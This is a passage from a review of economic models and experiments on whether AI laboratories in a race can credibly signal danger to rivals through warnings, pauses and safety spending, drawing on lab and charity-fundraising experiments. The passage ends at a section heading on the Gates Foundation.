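*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models both kinds of rivalry between two AI laboratories. Each laboratory has a private early-warning system and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper starts from the premise that a race makes warnings look manipulative, so evidence of imminent danger won't persuade a rival that suspects exaggeration.

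The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed enough to justify a new one. In this result, the laboratories wait until the risk is too high before they act, because they fear losing their position in the race, so even a compelling warning does not lead to joint safety work. Similarly, in the simple game at *r* = 0.25, A ignores half of the moderate dangers it finds, although both companies would be better off if each ran a programme.

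The other result is that a laboratory can destroy trust in all the evidence it shares by selectively disclosing its most alarming findings to make a warning sound more severe. Suppose, for illustration, that a test gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. If B knows that A ran one test and it raised the alarm, B should take the result seriously. But A may have run ten tests and published only the worst result. Even if there were no danger, ten tests would have a 65 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm. To interpret the alarm, B would have to know about the nine tests that raised none, and A has a motive to leave them out.

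According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. The calculation with *v* gives one reason, since a lie is less attractive when the listener may soon find out. It also suggests that the company with the most capable system will have trouble being believed. That company is likely to meet a new danger first, and a rival two years behind may have no model on which to repeat the test. In that case, sharing the test or giving the rival's staff access to the model would help more than a larger safety budget, though it might also give away technology.

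### What the loser keeps

B may believe the warning completely and still race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks) in which the winner takes nearly everything. The paper predicts that a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster, would have little effect unless it changed what the competitors stood to win or lose, though many people expect one to frighten competitors into cooperating. In the model, a warning shot speeds up the race if a competitor rates its own prospects above its rival's.

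A calculation that is not from the paper shows why the loser's share matters so much. Suppose the winner of a race earns 100 million dollars if there is no disaster, and a disaster leaves both companies with nothing. If B races, it has an even chance of winning. If B holds back, A is certain to win, but the reduced haste halves the risk of disaster.

| Risk of disaster if both race | Loser earns | B's expected profit if it races | B's expected profit if it holds back |
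|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 million | 81 million | 76 million |
| 60% | 80 million | 36 million | 56 million |
| 10% | Nothing | 45 million | 0 |
| 60% | Nothing | 20 million | 0 |

If the loser still earns 80 million, B holds back when a warning raises its estimate of the risk from 10 to 60 per cent. If the loser earns nothing, B races despite the same warning, though it expects less from the race. Companies care about survival in both cases, but one that expects losing to put it out of business has little to protect by holding back.

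*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore suggests relying on warnings severe enough to bring in outside liability, or on windfall clauses, under which a winner shares its profits. Either would change the payoffs in the table, which a warning alone does not do.

How much a losing AI company would keep is an open question. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons to expect an advantage for the company that deploys first. Its users supply data that improve the product, its own models help to build the next ones, and customers who have adapted their work to one AI system find it costly to switch. These advantages suggest that *r* is above zero. But the paper models the first mover's reward as a larger share of the market rather than all of it, and in such a market a credible warning can still affect what the follower does.

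### When a warning reveals a lead

B may learn about A's technology from A's warning, as well as about the danger. For example, to discover that a model can help design a weapon, A must have built such a model. B then learns that A has built one, and may be more alarmed by A's progress than by the weapon.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study what happens when competitors learn how capable their rivals are. In their model, two states race to build a powerful military technology. Each starts with a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it can use the technology without a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces its performance by one unit. The state that performs better is more likely to win, and the *decisiveness* of the race measures how much a small lead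 in performance improves the odds. If decisiveness is zero, performance has no effect and the winner is random.

In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety sharply for a chance to win if they learn they are close. The following figures are this report's own calculation from the model's set-up, for a race in which losing is as bad as a disaster and decisiveness is 4. If two states know they are level, each chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. If one state is ahead by one unit, which is the lead it would give up by choosing perfect safety, it can do so and still win 78 per cent of the time. The state behind chooses a safety of only 0.32, but it seldom wins, so the chance of a disaster is about 15 per cent.

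The gap makes the trailing state more reckless, just as people who fell behind in the experiment acted less safely. The gap still makes the race safer overall, but that depends on the loser's recklessness doing no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety affects everyone, and find these more dangerous because each side can rely on the other's precautions.

If decisiveness is 2 or less, two evenly matched states with the same payoffs choose perfect safety, because cutting corners improves their odds too little to be worth the risk. In a plain-language summary that applies the work to AI laboratories, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager report that, at moderate decisiveness, the race is most dangerous when each competitor knows only its own capability. Public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. They tentatively favour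 openness about capabilities early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and they warn readers not to rely heavily on any one model, including theirs.

Secrecy can also be dangerous, because a company that overestimates its rival may rush for no reason. The United States developed the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known Germany would fail.

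In this model, the competitors know how safety choices affect the risk of disaster, and the hidden fact is capability. A real warning could reveal both the danger and the company's capability, with opposite effects on a rival. Suppose A publishes results showing that its new model is dangerous and only slightly better than B's. B learns that the danger is larger than it thought, which is a reason to slow down, and that A is close enough to catch, which in a decisive race is a reason to speed up. A could reduce this problem by having an outside body report the danger without details of the model's abilities, but B would then find the evidence harder to check.

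### Waiting for the rival's experiment

B sometimes delays its product because it would rather let A find out what goes wrong, so delay is not always caution about a shared danger.

Choi and colleagues model two companies that each choose whether to deploy an AI system now or later. Each system may turn out to be unsafe, and the two risks are correlated because companies build their systems in similar ways. If one company deploys now, everyone in the market learns whether its system is safe, and the other company learns something about its own. A company that waits can run beta tests (trials before release), but their results are imperfect. The company that deploys first gains a larger share of the market.

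As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the equilibrium passes through three stages. At low risk, both companies may deploy too early, because each wants the first mover's reward. At higher risk, fewer companies deploy than would maximise their joint profit, because each would like to learn from the other's experience without deploying first. At very high risk, neither company deploys early, which is also what they would choose if they cooperated.

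A's visible caution could therefore have different effects depending on what B believed beforehand. If A's delay moves B's estimate from the low range to the very high range, B waits too, and it looks as though A's signal has worked. If the delay moves B's estimate only into the middle range, B may also wait, but in the hope that A will eventually go first. Someone who saw only the two release dates could not tell these cases apart. B's use of the extra time would be a clue, because a company that feared a shared danger would have reason to run more tests of its own, while one waiting to learn from A's experience could save the money.

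A's delay also prevents B from learning from the results of A's deployment, which would teach B more if their systems were more alike. However, Choi and colleagues find that a higher correlation between the risks makes premature deployment more likely. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a company that hesitates is more likely to face a successful competitor.

Sometimes early deployment by both companies is only one of several possible equilibria. Each company deploys early because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. A public delay by A might end such a race even if B learned nothing about the danger, because B would no longer expect A to deploy early.

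The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent further harm. This assumption fits a product that gives bad advice better than a disaster that ruins both companies. If the first accident could be such a disaster, B might not survive to use the results of A's deployment, so waiting for them doesn't protect anyone.

### Stopping when rivals find out late

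In the models so far, B could always see what A did. But an AI company can announce that it has stopped developing more powerful models and continue in private, and its rivals may take months to discover whether it really stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this problem in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, each of two companies advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. The risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on the more advanced technology, and disappears once both companies have stopped. A company that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built, but its earnings shrink while its rival continues.

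If each company immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends. It goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, but no further than the point at which a company would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that its rival was standing still. A company that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If a rival takes time to find out that a company has stopped, the company's profits shrink in the meantime, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, for which I take the unit of time to be a year for illustration. Money next year is worth about 10 per cent less than money now, a company's own progress raises its profits by 50 per cent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25 per cent a year. While either company continues, disasters arrive at an average rate of one a year. Each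 company's expected future profits are worth 10 years of current profit if both stop now, about 1.2 years if both continue, and about 0.7 years if it stops and its rival never does.

Both companies would be far better off if they stopped together. But if detection takes more than 15 years on average, it is an equilibrium for both to race until the disaster. With shorter delays, the race ends in every equilibrium, though each company still prefers to stop second and they go slightly past the safe point. The 15-year threshold would be lower if progress were more profitable or the companies were less patient, and higher if the technology were more dangerous, because continuing to race would then be worth less.

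Because a 15-year delay is so long, late detection alone looks like a small problem when the danger is this extreme. Distrust is a more serious problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop under any circumstances. Three outcomes are possible, depending on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is willing to stop.

If trust is low, neither company ever stops and the disaster is certain. If trust is medium, there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, companies that are willing to stop do so together at once, and in the other, both keep racing because neither will stop first. If trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile against a rival that seems likely to hold out. The probability that two willing companies still fail to stop has an upper limit, which falls with the square of the odds that a rival is willing.

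Faster detection can make things worse when two companies have agreed to stop at the same time. Suppose both have agreed to stop today. Each could break the agreement, wait until it saw that the other had really stopped, and then stop too. If news takes years, waiting means years of danger, so it is better to stop on time. But when news takes only weeks, waiting adds little danger, and two companies that both reason this way never stop. For a company that stops first and hopes its rival will follow, faster detection only helps, because it shortens the time the company is exposed.

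The following results from the example assume that each company sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop.

| Average time before a rival notices a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Willing companies stop together, or both race on |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race on |
| Less than about 7 months | One stops first and the other follows, though failure remains possible |

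At this level of trust, even instant detection leaves the upper limit on failure at about 30 per cent. But by the same formulas, faster detection does harm only if each company thinks there is between about a 7 and a 12 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Above that range, it never makes matters worse. The range is so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example, so even a small chance of cooperation is valuable. If less were at stake, companies would need more trust.

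In these models, a company may not know what its rival has done or what kind of company it is, but both companies know the danger exactly. When B discovers that A has stopped, it learns that A is a company that stops, but nothing about the size of the danger. A real pause could convey both. If B already feared the technology but doubted A's good faith, the pause would help by showing that A was willing to stop. If B trusted A but thought the danger was small, the pause would help only if B could rule out other reasons for it, such as A having a comfortable lead.

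### When a front-runner's pause pays

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Companies can pause and restart, and the safety threshold rises at a steady speed as safety research progresses. In the racing pattern, both companies always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, which is the equilibrium with restraint described earlier, a front-runner that is not too far beyond the threshold waits for its rival, and the two then advance together no faster than the threshold rises.

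Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the hazard, the rate at which disasters occur once capabilities are beyond the threshold. Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *s* the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development. If the hazard is constant beyond the threshold, the boundaries are as follows.

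| Hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − *s*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *s*)*α* | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *s*)*α* | Pacing only |

Racing is faster than the safe speed by 1 − *s*. When both companies race, each one's profit grows by *α* from its own progress and shrinks by *β* from its rival's, so each gains *α* − *β*. If the hazard is smaller than that gain, they prefer racing even to a perfectly reliable agreement to slow down. But a company that slows down alone gives up the full *α*, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. So it takes a larger hazard to make a company slow down when its rival never will.

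Stronger rivalry (a larger *β*) lowers the first boundary and doesn't change the other. Pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger because the companies gain less from racing together. A larger *r* had the opposite effect in the simple game, ending cooperation, but in that game each company spends once and B can take A's money and do nothing. In this model, each company watches the other continuously and can resume racing if its rival does.

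Between the two boundaries, pausing helps the front-runner only if the rival responds well. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the front-runner is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is slightly behind. If the front-runner races at once, its prospects are worth 0.345 per unit of current profit. If it keeps to the speed of safety until the rival catches up, and the rival then goes on racing, they are worth 0.340. A fresh calculation with the same numbers gives 0.370 if the rival then keeps to the speed of safety too. Compared with racing at once, the front-runner would lose about 1.5 per cent if the rival kept racing and gain about 7 per cent if it didn't. Slowing down would therefore be the better choice if the front-runner thought the rival had a more than 17 per cent chance of keeping to the speed of safety, and could race again if it was wrong.

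Both companies know the hazard in this model too, but the boundaries suggest how a believed warning would work. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, so that the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A warning that raised B's estimate of a constant hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make joint restraint possible but would not guarantee it, because racing would still be an equilibrium. A would also have to persuade B that it intended to pace. If the warning raised B's estimate to 1.2, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. A warning about the danger changes neither a company's impatience nor the value of winning.

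A front-runner that does not pause may still know that the danger is large. Even in the pacing pattern, it keeps racing if its capabilities are far beyond the safety threshold, because its existing systems would remain dangerous during a pause and waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long to be worth the lost growth. In some cases it races a little further and then pauses. B could therefore be wrong to find A's continued speed reassuring, especially if A had moved quickly for years before it began to worry.

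Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop models internally and release them after a fixed delay, so that rivals see only old capabilities. A company could then break an agreement to pace, race in secret for the length of the delay, and keep a permanent lead after its rival found out. When the hazard lies between the boundaries, the agreement holds only if the delay is short enough. Shorter delays always help here, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, because neither company suspects that the other would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example by letting an outside evaluator follow their research from within.

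## Laboratory experiments on following an informed leader

The models assume that B can work out what A knows from what A spends, and that A foresees this. To test whether people reason this way, several economists have put students in the two roles and paid them according to their choices.

Potters and colleagues recruited 192 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham to play their game. In each round, a player could keep 40 pence or contribute it, and a contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence (*m* = 0, 0.75 or 1.5). Each session had six leaders and six followers, who kept their roles for 18 rounds but changed partners after every round. No one met the same partner more than three times, so players had little chance to reward or punish each other for earlier choices. The students earned £11.52 on average for less than an hour.

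Each student played one of four versions of the game. In two, only the leader learned *m* before choosing, and in the other two both players did. The follower either saw the leader's choice before choosing or chose without seeing it.

| | Only the leader knows *m*, choice hidden | Only the leader knows *m*, choice seen | Both know *m*, choice hidden | Both know *m*, choice seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
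| Leaders who contribute when *m* is 0.75 | 15% | 75% | 16% | 27% |
| Followers who contribute when *m* is 0.75 | 29% | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| Average contributions per session (maximum 216) | 76.75 | 117.25 | 86.50 | 80.75 |

### When only the leader knows the return

Letting followers see the leader's choice raised total contributions by about half when *m* was secret. Each of the four sessions in which followers could see the choice had a higher total than any of the four in which they could not. If visibility made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 70 times.

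Followers copied 80.6 per cent of leaders' contributions. When the leader kept the money, 92.2 per cent of followers kept theirs too. A leader's contribution therefore raised the chance that the follower would contribute by about 73 percentage points. That is more than twice the roughly 33 points needed for a leader to gain on average at an *m* of 0.75, where contributing costs the leader 10 pence and a follower's contribution earns the leader 30.

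Most leaders seem to have understood this. They almost never contributed when *m* was 0 and almost always did when it was 1.5, whether or not anyone was watching. At the middle value of *m*, being watched affected whether they contributed, as the theory predicts.

Followers also earned more by copying the leader, though only slightly more when the leader contributed. After seeing a contribution, followers who copied it earned 91.0 pence on average, and those who didn't earned 85.9. After seeing the leader hold back, a follower who contributed anyway earned 12.9 pence instead of 40.

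The students needed little practice. In the first round, 75 per cent of leaders facing an *m* of 0.75 contributed, and followers copied 69 per cent of contributions. Potters and colleagues consider this unusual. In an earlier experiment on companies that set prices to deter competitors, players at first ignored what their choices revealed and took many rounds to learn to consider it.

### Taking away the secret

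Reciprocity could produce the same results, so Potters and colleagues also ran the game with *m* known to both players. The follower then had nothing to learn about *m* from the leader's choice.

The comparison depends on the rounds in which *m* was 0.75. At 0 and 1.5, both players have a clear self-interested choice, and nearly all of them made it. At 0.75, a follower who contributes loses 10 pence and gives the leader 30, so only someone who cares about fairness or about the leader would contribute. An uninformed follower would also expect a return of 0.75 before seeing the leader's choice, which makes these rounds a fair match for the game in which only the leader knows *m*.

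With *m* known to be 0.75, followers contributed a third of the time when the leader had, and never when the leader had not, so some of them did reciprocate. But a leader who is followed a third of the time only breaks even by contributing, and only 27 per cent of leaders contributed. Most leaders held back and their followers did the same, so followers contributed less often than when they couldn't see what the leader did. The changes in total contributions and earnings were not statistically significant.

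Potters and colleagues conclude that signalling, rather than reciprocity, made leadership succeed when *m* was secret. That seems right for this game, with two qualifications. First, the 48-point difference between 81 and 33 should not all be attributed to information. Copying the leader's contribution when *m* was secret was profitable on average, so followers who wanted to be kind could do so without expecting to lose money. Second, four sessions of each version are too few to rule out a modest effect of leadership when *m* is known.

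The experiment also tested the surprising prediction that the two players earn more together when the follower doesn't know *m*. Combined earnings did not differ significantly between the two versions in which followers saw the leader. Uninformed followers contributed more often at 0.75, but they sometimes failed to contribute at 1.5, which informed followers rarely did. A missed contribution costs the pair 80 pence at 1.5 and 20 pence at 0.75, so one missed contribution at 1.5 cancels the gain from four extra contributions at 0.75. For two companies, even if they aren't rivals, this is a reason to prefer proof of A's test results to a signal when grave dangers are a real possibility.

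### Reciprocity in a harder game

Meidinger and Villeval (2002) reached a different conclusion in *Leadership in Teams*. They tested two ways Hermalin's informed leader could convince a follower. One was to let the follower see the leader's effort, as in the game above, and they found that this worked more through reciprocity than through signalling.

Potters and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Their own game has only one equilibrium, in which the pair earns the highest possible total and splits it equally, so nobody has to choose between self-interest, efficiency and fairness. Meidinger and Villeval's game is more complicated and has several equilibria, none of which is efficient or pays the two players equally. Their players also interacted repeatedly, which leaves more room for reciprocity than a game among near-strangers.

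Large AI companies look more like the players in the harder game. They deal with each other repeatedly, they don't gain equally from safety work, and they may not share an idea of how a rival should respond. So reciprocity is a more likely reason for B to match A's programme than the Nottingham results suggest.

In the second method, which Hermalin called leading by sacrifice, the leader gives up part of their own payoff. Meidinger and Villeval found that the sacrifice was a truthful signal when neither player kept the money, but not when the follower received it. A conference version, *Leadership by Signaling in Teams*, attributes the latter result to leaders not using payments to the follower to communicate truthfully.

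One possible reason is that a payment to the follower is also a gift, so a leader who hopes for a favour in return has a motive to make it whatever the facts are. If companies behave similarly, B would learn less about the danger if A gave it safety tools than if A delayed its own product at the same expense, though the tools might still be more useful to B.

### Choosing to be seen

In these experiments, the experimenter decided whether the follower saw the leader's choice, but companies often decide for themselves whether to show their safety work. In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) let the players, 48 students, vote before each round on whether the uninformed player would see the informed player's choice. They voted before the informed player learned *m*, and the choice was shown only if both players agreed.

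The two players agreed to make the informed player's choice visible in 81 per cent of 432 cases. Uninformed players voted to see the choice 99 per cent of the time, and informed players voted to show it 82 per cent of the time. When *m* was 0.75, informed players contributed 80 per cent of the time when their choice was visible and 7 per cent when it wasn't. Both players earned about 30 per cent more in the rounds where the choice was visible.

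In the last nine rounds, 11 of the 24 informed players voted at least once to conceal their choice. Followers had copied these 11 slightly less often in the first half of the experiment, 79 per cent of the time compared with 87 per cent for the other informed players, which may help explain their votes. *After you* also suggests that they acted on instinct, because people are used to benefiting from seeing what others do while concealing what they do themselves. A company's lawyers might have the same instinct about safety records, and perhaps better reasons for concealing them.

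Uninformed players contributed 22 per cent of the time after a failed vote, compared with about a third of the time when the experimenter kept the informed player's choice hidden. They may have felt less generous towards someone who had just refused to be watched. Informed players also contributed less after a failed vote, even when *m* was 1.5 and contributing was in their own interest. This may be partly because those who voted to hide were already less inclined to contribute.

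Total contributions were higher when the experimenter made the choice visible in every round than when players voted, because voting left some pairs without a visible choice. This result supports requiring companies to disclose their safety spending. However, the students voted before they knew *m*, so a vote to hide the choice could not reveal anything about *m*. A company usually knows its test results before it decides what to show, so its silence might reveal something about the risk.

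The secret-return results in the 2007 paper come from the same sessions in which the experimenter set the order. The two papers therefore don't confirm each other independently, though the voting sessions are additional evidence that followers copy the leader.

Abe, Kobayashi and Suehiro (2010) let team members decide who would lead. When each person had private information about how productive the team would be, those with higher expectations led and those with lower expectations followed. Leadership did not emerge when everyone had complete information, or when the researchers changed the payoffs to include a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by holding back, no matter what the other does, although both would gain if both contributed.

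That last result is relevant to competitors because, in the earlier calculation, two companies also face a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is above 1/2, even if the danger is grave.

### What leaders say while they act

A company that delays a product usually also explains why. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, added messages from the leader to the game of Potters and colleagues. Ninety-six students at Tilburg University played 21 rounds. The three values were the same, but a contribution was now worth twice as much to the other player as to the person who made it. Some leaders could not send a message. Others had to name one value, which could be false. A third group could also name several values or send a blank message.

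The version without messages nearly repeats the original experiment in another country, and the results were similar. Leaders contributed 3 per cent of the time when the value was 0, 68 per cent when it was 0.75 and 94 per cent when it was 1.5. Followers copied 84.5 per cent of contributions.

A leader who finds a value of 0.75 has a reason to hide it, because a follower who knew the value would do better to keep their money. Among leaders who had to name one value, more than 70 per cent lied in this situation, most often by contributing and saying the value was 1.5. They usually told the truth when the value was 0 or 1.5.

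Followers in that version responded to what leaders said, copying 83.9 per cent of contributions that came with a claim of 1.5 but only 32.5 per cent of those that came with an admission of 0.75. Followers in Nottingham copied almost the same share, a third, when they knew *m* was 0.75. In both experiments, they copied these contributions even though they had been told that doing so would cost them money.

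Leaders who could be vague lied less. When the value was 0.75, the share who contributed and claimed 1.5 fell from 43 to 18 per cent, and many sent a blank message or said "0.75 or 1.5" instead. Their vagueness should have given them away, because leaders who found a value of 1.5 usually said so plainly. When a leader contributed and said "0.75 or 1.5", Serra-Garcia and colleagues put the chance that the value was 1.5 at only 7 per cent, so a follower who noticed the pattern would have kept their money.

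Followers copied 71 per cent of contributions that came with the message "0.75 or 1.5", 79 per cent of those with a blank message and 74 per cent of those with an open admission of 0.75. With more kinds of message to interpret, they mostly ignored the messages and watched what the leader did, so contributions and earnings were about the same in all three versions.

This suggests that a company's spending can warn its rivals even when its statement about the danger is vague or exaggerated. If companies that find grave dangers describe them plainly, an expensive programme with a vague explanation probably indicates a moderate danger. B has analysts who can study A's past statements, so B might draw this conclusion even though the students did not.

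Leaders' messages did more harm in a related experiment that Serra-Garcia and colleagues summarise. Both players chose at the same time, so the follower could hear the leader but not see what the leader did. Leaders with a value of 0.75 exaggerated it and kept their own money. When they had to talk about their planned contribution instead, they contributed significantly more. Perhaps people find it harder to lie about what they are about to do than about what they know. If so, "we will spend 10 million dollars on this" deserves somewhat more trust than "the danger is large", even before anyone can check the spending.

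### Leaders with nothing to reveal

Many more experiments have studied leaders who know no more than anyone else. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2024) combined the original data from 14 of them. In each, one randomly chosen group member contributed to a shared fund before the others. Everyone knew what contributions were worth. Each member would earn most by contributing nothing, but the group would earn most if everyone contributed everything. The Nottingham game is similar when both players know that *m* is 0.75, but in these experiments the groups were larger, members could choose how much to give, and the groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds.

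Leading by example worked better in these studies. In the eleven that also had groups without a leader, having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 per cent of the money that members could give, depending on what Eisenkopf and Kölpin adjusted for. On average, leaders gave 60 per cent of their money and followers gave 48 per cent, about four-fifths as much. In another meta-analysis of such experiments, followers gave 79 per cent as much as the leader.

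The most likely reason for the contrast with Nottingham is that these groups stayed together. Someone who expects to meet the same people again can encourage them by giving and discourage them by holding back. But Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only studies with fixed groups, so they can't test this explanation with their data. Their figures also show that average contributions were lower with a leader in three of the eleven studies.

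Because followers only partly match the leader, leaders earn less than their followers, which Eisenkopf and Kölpin call the "leader's curse". Leading can still be better than not leading. When a leader contributed an extra pound, each follower contributed about 70 pence more. In a group of four where each pound contributed returns 40 pence to everyone, the leader would get back £1.24, made up of 40 pence from the extra pound and 84 pence from the followers' response. This assumes the leader's pound causes the response, which the correlation can't establish because some groups are more generous than others. The second meta-analysis finds that leaders are usually no worse off than an average member of a group without a leader, but few people want to lead.

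Even without private information, a company may be able to get a rival to spend more on safety if it goes first, keeps spending and faces the same rival every year.

Group size is one feature of these experiments that limits what companies could expect from setting an example. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader raises contributions by about 17 percentage points in a group of three and 11 points in a group of four, but by almost nothing in a group of six. The figure for six is uncertain because most of the groups had three or four members and the value of contributing also varied between studies. Still, it agrees with the models, in which leading by example has less effect as the number of followers grows.

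Companies may also benefit unequally from safety research, which may be worth more to a company with many products in use than to one that has released few. Yu and Kocher (2020), one of the studies in the meta-analysis, gave some group members twice as much as others from each contribution. Average contributions were 36 per cent of the available money without a leader and 43 per cent with one. That gap is about one and a half times its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, so the leader may have made no difference.

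Contributions also fell over the rounds, with or without a leader. The decline was about half a percentage point per round slower in groups with a leader, but this difference is no longer significant when Eisenkopf and Kölpin leave out one particular study. In the second meta-analysis, leadership worked better when members could reward or punish each other, and worse when the leader changed frequently.

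### Adding a rival to the experiment

None of the students in the Nottingham or Tilburg experiments could gain from a false alarm. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether people can read a signal, but they provide little evidence about whether a company would believe a competitor.

The Nottingham results suggest that a little rivalry might be enough to change the outcome. Followers who copied a contribution earned about 5 pence more than those who didn't. If contributing had also transferred more than about 5 pence from the contributor to their partner, students might still have copied out of habit or kindness, but they would no longer have earned more by doing so. This threshold is close to the limit of 1/8 of a unit in the earlier calculation with *r*, since a unit here is 40 pence.

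An experimenter could also easily add the rivalry gain by paying the leader an extra 80 pence whenever the follower contributed. This matches a *g* of 2 in the earlier model, where followers copy only half of all contributions. The Tilburg followers overlooked fairly obvious clues about what their leaders knew, so students might copy more than half and lose money to leaders who bluff. Companies that already distrust each other might make the opposite mistake and ignore true warnings.

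The small stakes in these games affect the logic less than the consequences of a mistake. A follower who copied at the wrong time lost 10 or 40 pence and played again a minute later. A company that stops a product launch because of a rival's warning could lose a market, and one that ignores the warning could be ruined. When more is at stake, people may reason more carefully, or they may become more cautious about trusting anyone. The student experiments can't show which is true.

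The students also knew things that B would have to guess. The experimenter told them that the three values were equally likely and that the leader knew the true one. After each round they found out what the value had been, so they could learn whether copying was a good choice. The high rate of copying in the first round shows that they didn't depend on this feedback. But B might never get such feedback about a rare disaster. If A spends heavily, B follows and nothing goes wrong, neither company may ever find out whether the danger was small or the spending prevented a disaster.

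## Field experiments with lead gifts and local leaders

The students in the laboratory knew the possible values of a contribution and who had been told the actual one. Households that receive a charity's appeal know much less. Krasteva and Saboury (2018), in *Informative fundraising*, cite a 2015 survey in which 49 per cent of donors did not know how charities used their money. They add that between 2007 and 2010 Charity Navigator, an American rating agency, gave nearly a third of the charities it rated a performance rating of poor or exceptionally poor.

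A large early gift could suggest to donors that someone better informed thinks well of the charity, much as A's programme could suggest to B that the danger is large. Researchers can test this with real donations by randomly sending different letters to similar households. But donors might follow a first gift for reasons unrelated to the charity's quality. The gift may bring a target within reach, they may want to return a kindness, or they may look up to the giver.

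### Part of the price of a computer

For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida in late 1999 to raise money for a new environmental research centre at a university. All the households had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. The researchers divided them into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy one $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10, 33 or 67 per cent of the price, and promised half of the groups a refund if the group missed its target. Each row of the table combines a group that was promised a refund with one that was not.

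| Share of the price already in hand | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $16 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $40 | $3,260 |

More early money brought in more donors and larger gifts. The number of gifts over $20 rose from 13 to 69, while the number under $10 fell from 21 to 6.

The refund offer tests whether this happened because the target was closer. A household that will get its money back loses nothing if the appeal fails, so it should care little about how much the centre already has. Yet giving rose from $379 to $1,775 in the groups with a refund, and from $202 to $1,485 in those without. List and Lucking-Reiley conclude that Andreoni's theory of minimum sums may predict the right effect for the wrong reason. The refund doesn't completely rule out closeness to the target as an explanation, because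 some people won't bother to write a cheque for a computer they expect nobody to buy.

A wish to pay a fair share can't explain the result either. The amount still needed fell from $5.40 to $2 for each of 500 households, so people with that motive should have given less. Reciprocity and admiration for the giver also seem unlikely, since the letters named no donor. Two main explanations remain, which the experiment cannot separate. The early money may have persuaded households that the centre was good, or it may have set a standard for how much to give.

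The researchers chose the number, and the centre was the same in every letter. If households took the number as a sign that the centre was good, they were reading too much into it. A follower's response therefore does not prove that the leader knew anything, and B could be misled in the same way by a rival that spends heavily on a guess.

The response was also smaller than the early money that produced it. Raising the early money for the two computers from 10 to 67 per cent took another $3,400 and brought in another $2,679 in donations, or 79 cents per dollar. A fund-raiser who had to supply the early money would lose money. Company A might still gain from a response of that size, because its own programme also protects it.

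### When the target matters

The target probably wasn't the main reason for the Florida result, but targets can matter elsewhere. In *Seeds to Succeed*, Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009) put 168 students in pairs and told them exactly what contributions were worth, so nobody could learn about quality from a first gift. Each unit contributed paid each player 50 cents. A player's first three units cost 40 cents each, the next four cost 70 cents each and the last three cost $1.10 each. With no target, a player would earn the most by giving three units, whatever the other gave.

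In some sessions, neither student received anything unless the pair gave at least six units. Supplying all six alone would cost $3.30 and return only $3.00, so a student who expected nothing from the partner should give nothing. But if one student gave one unit first, the other could supply the remaining five for $2.60 and make a profit.

This target was too low for a first gift to help. Students who chose at the same time gave more than without a target, apparently to make sure of reaching it, and contributions fell when one player went first. When Bracha and colleagues set a higher target, pairs who chose at the same time often missed it, and letting one player go first solved the problem.

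Some safety measures have a target like this. If A withholds a dangerous feature and B releases it, A's restraint may protect nobody. B might withhold the feature too because its own restraint has now become useful, without having learned anything about the danger.

### Naming the Gates Foundation

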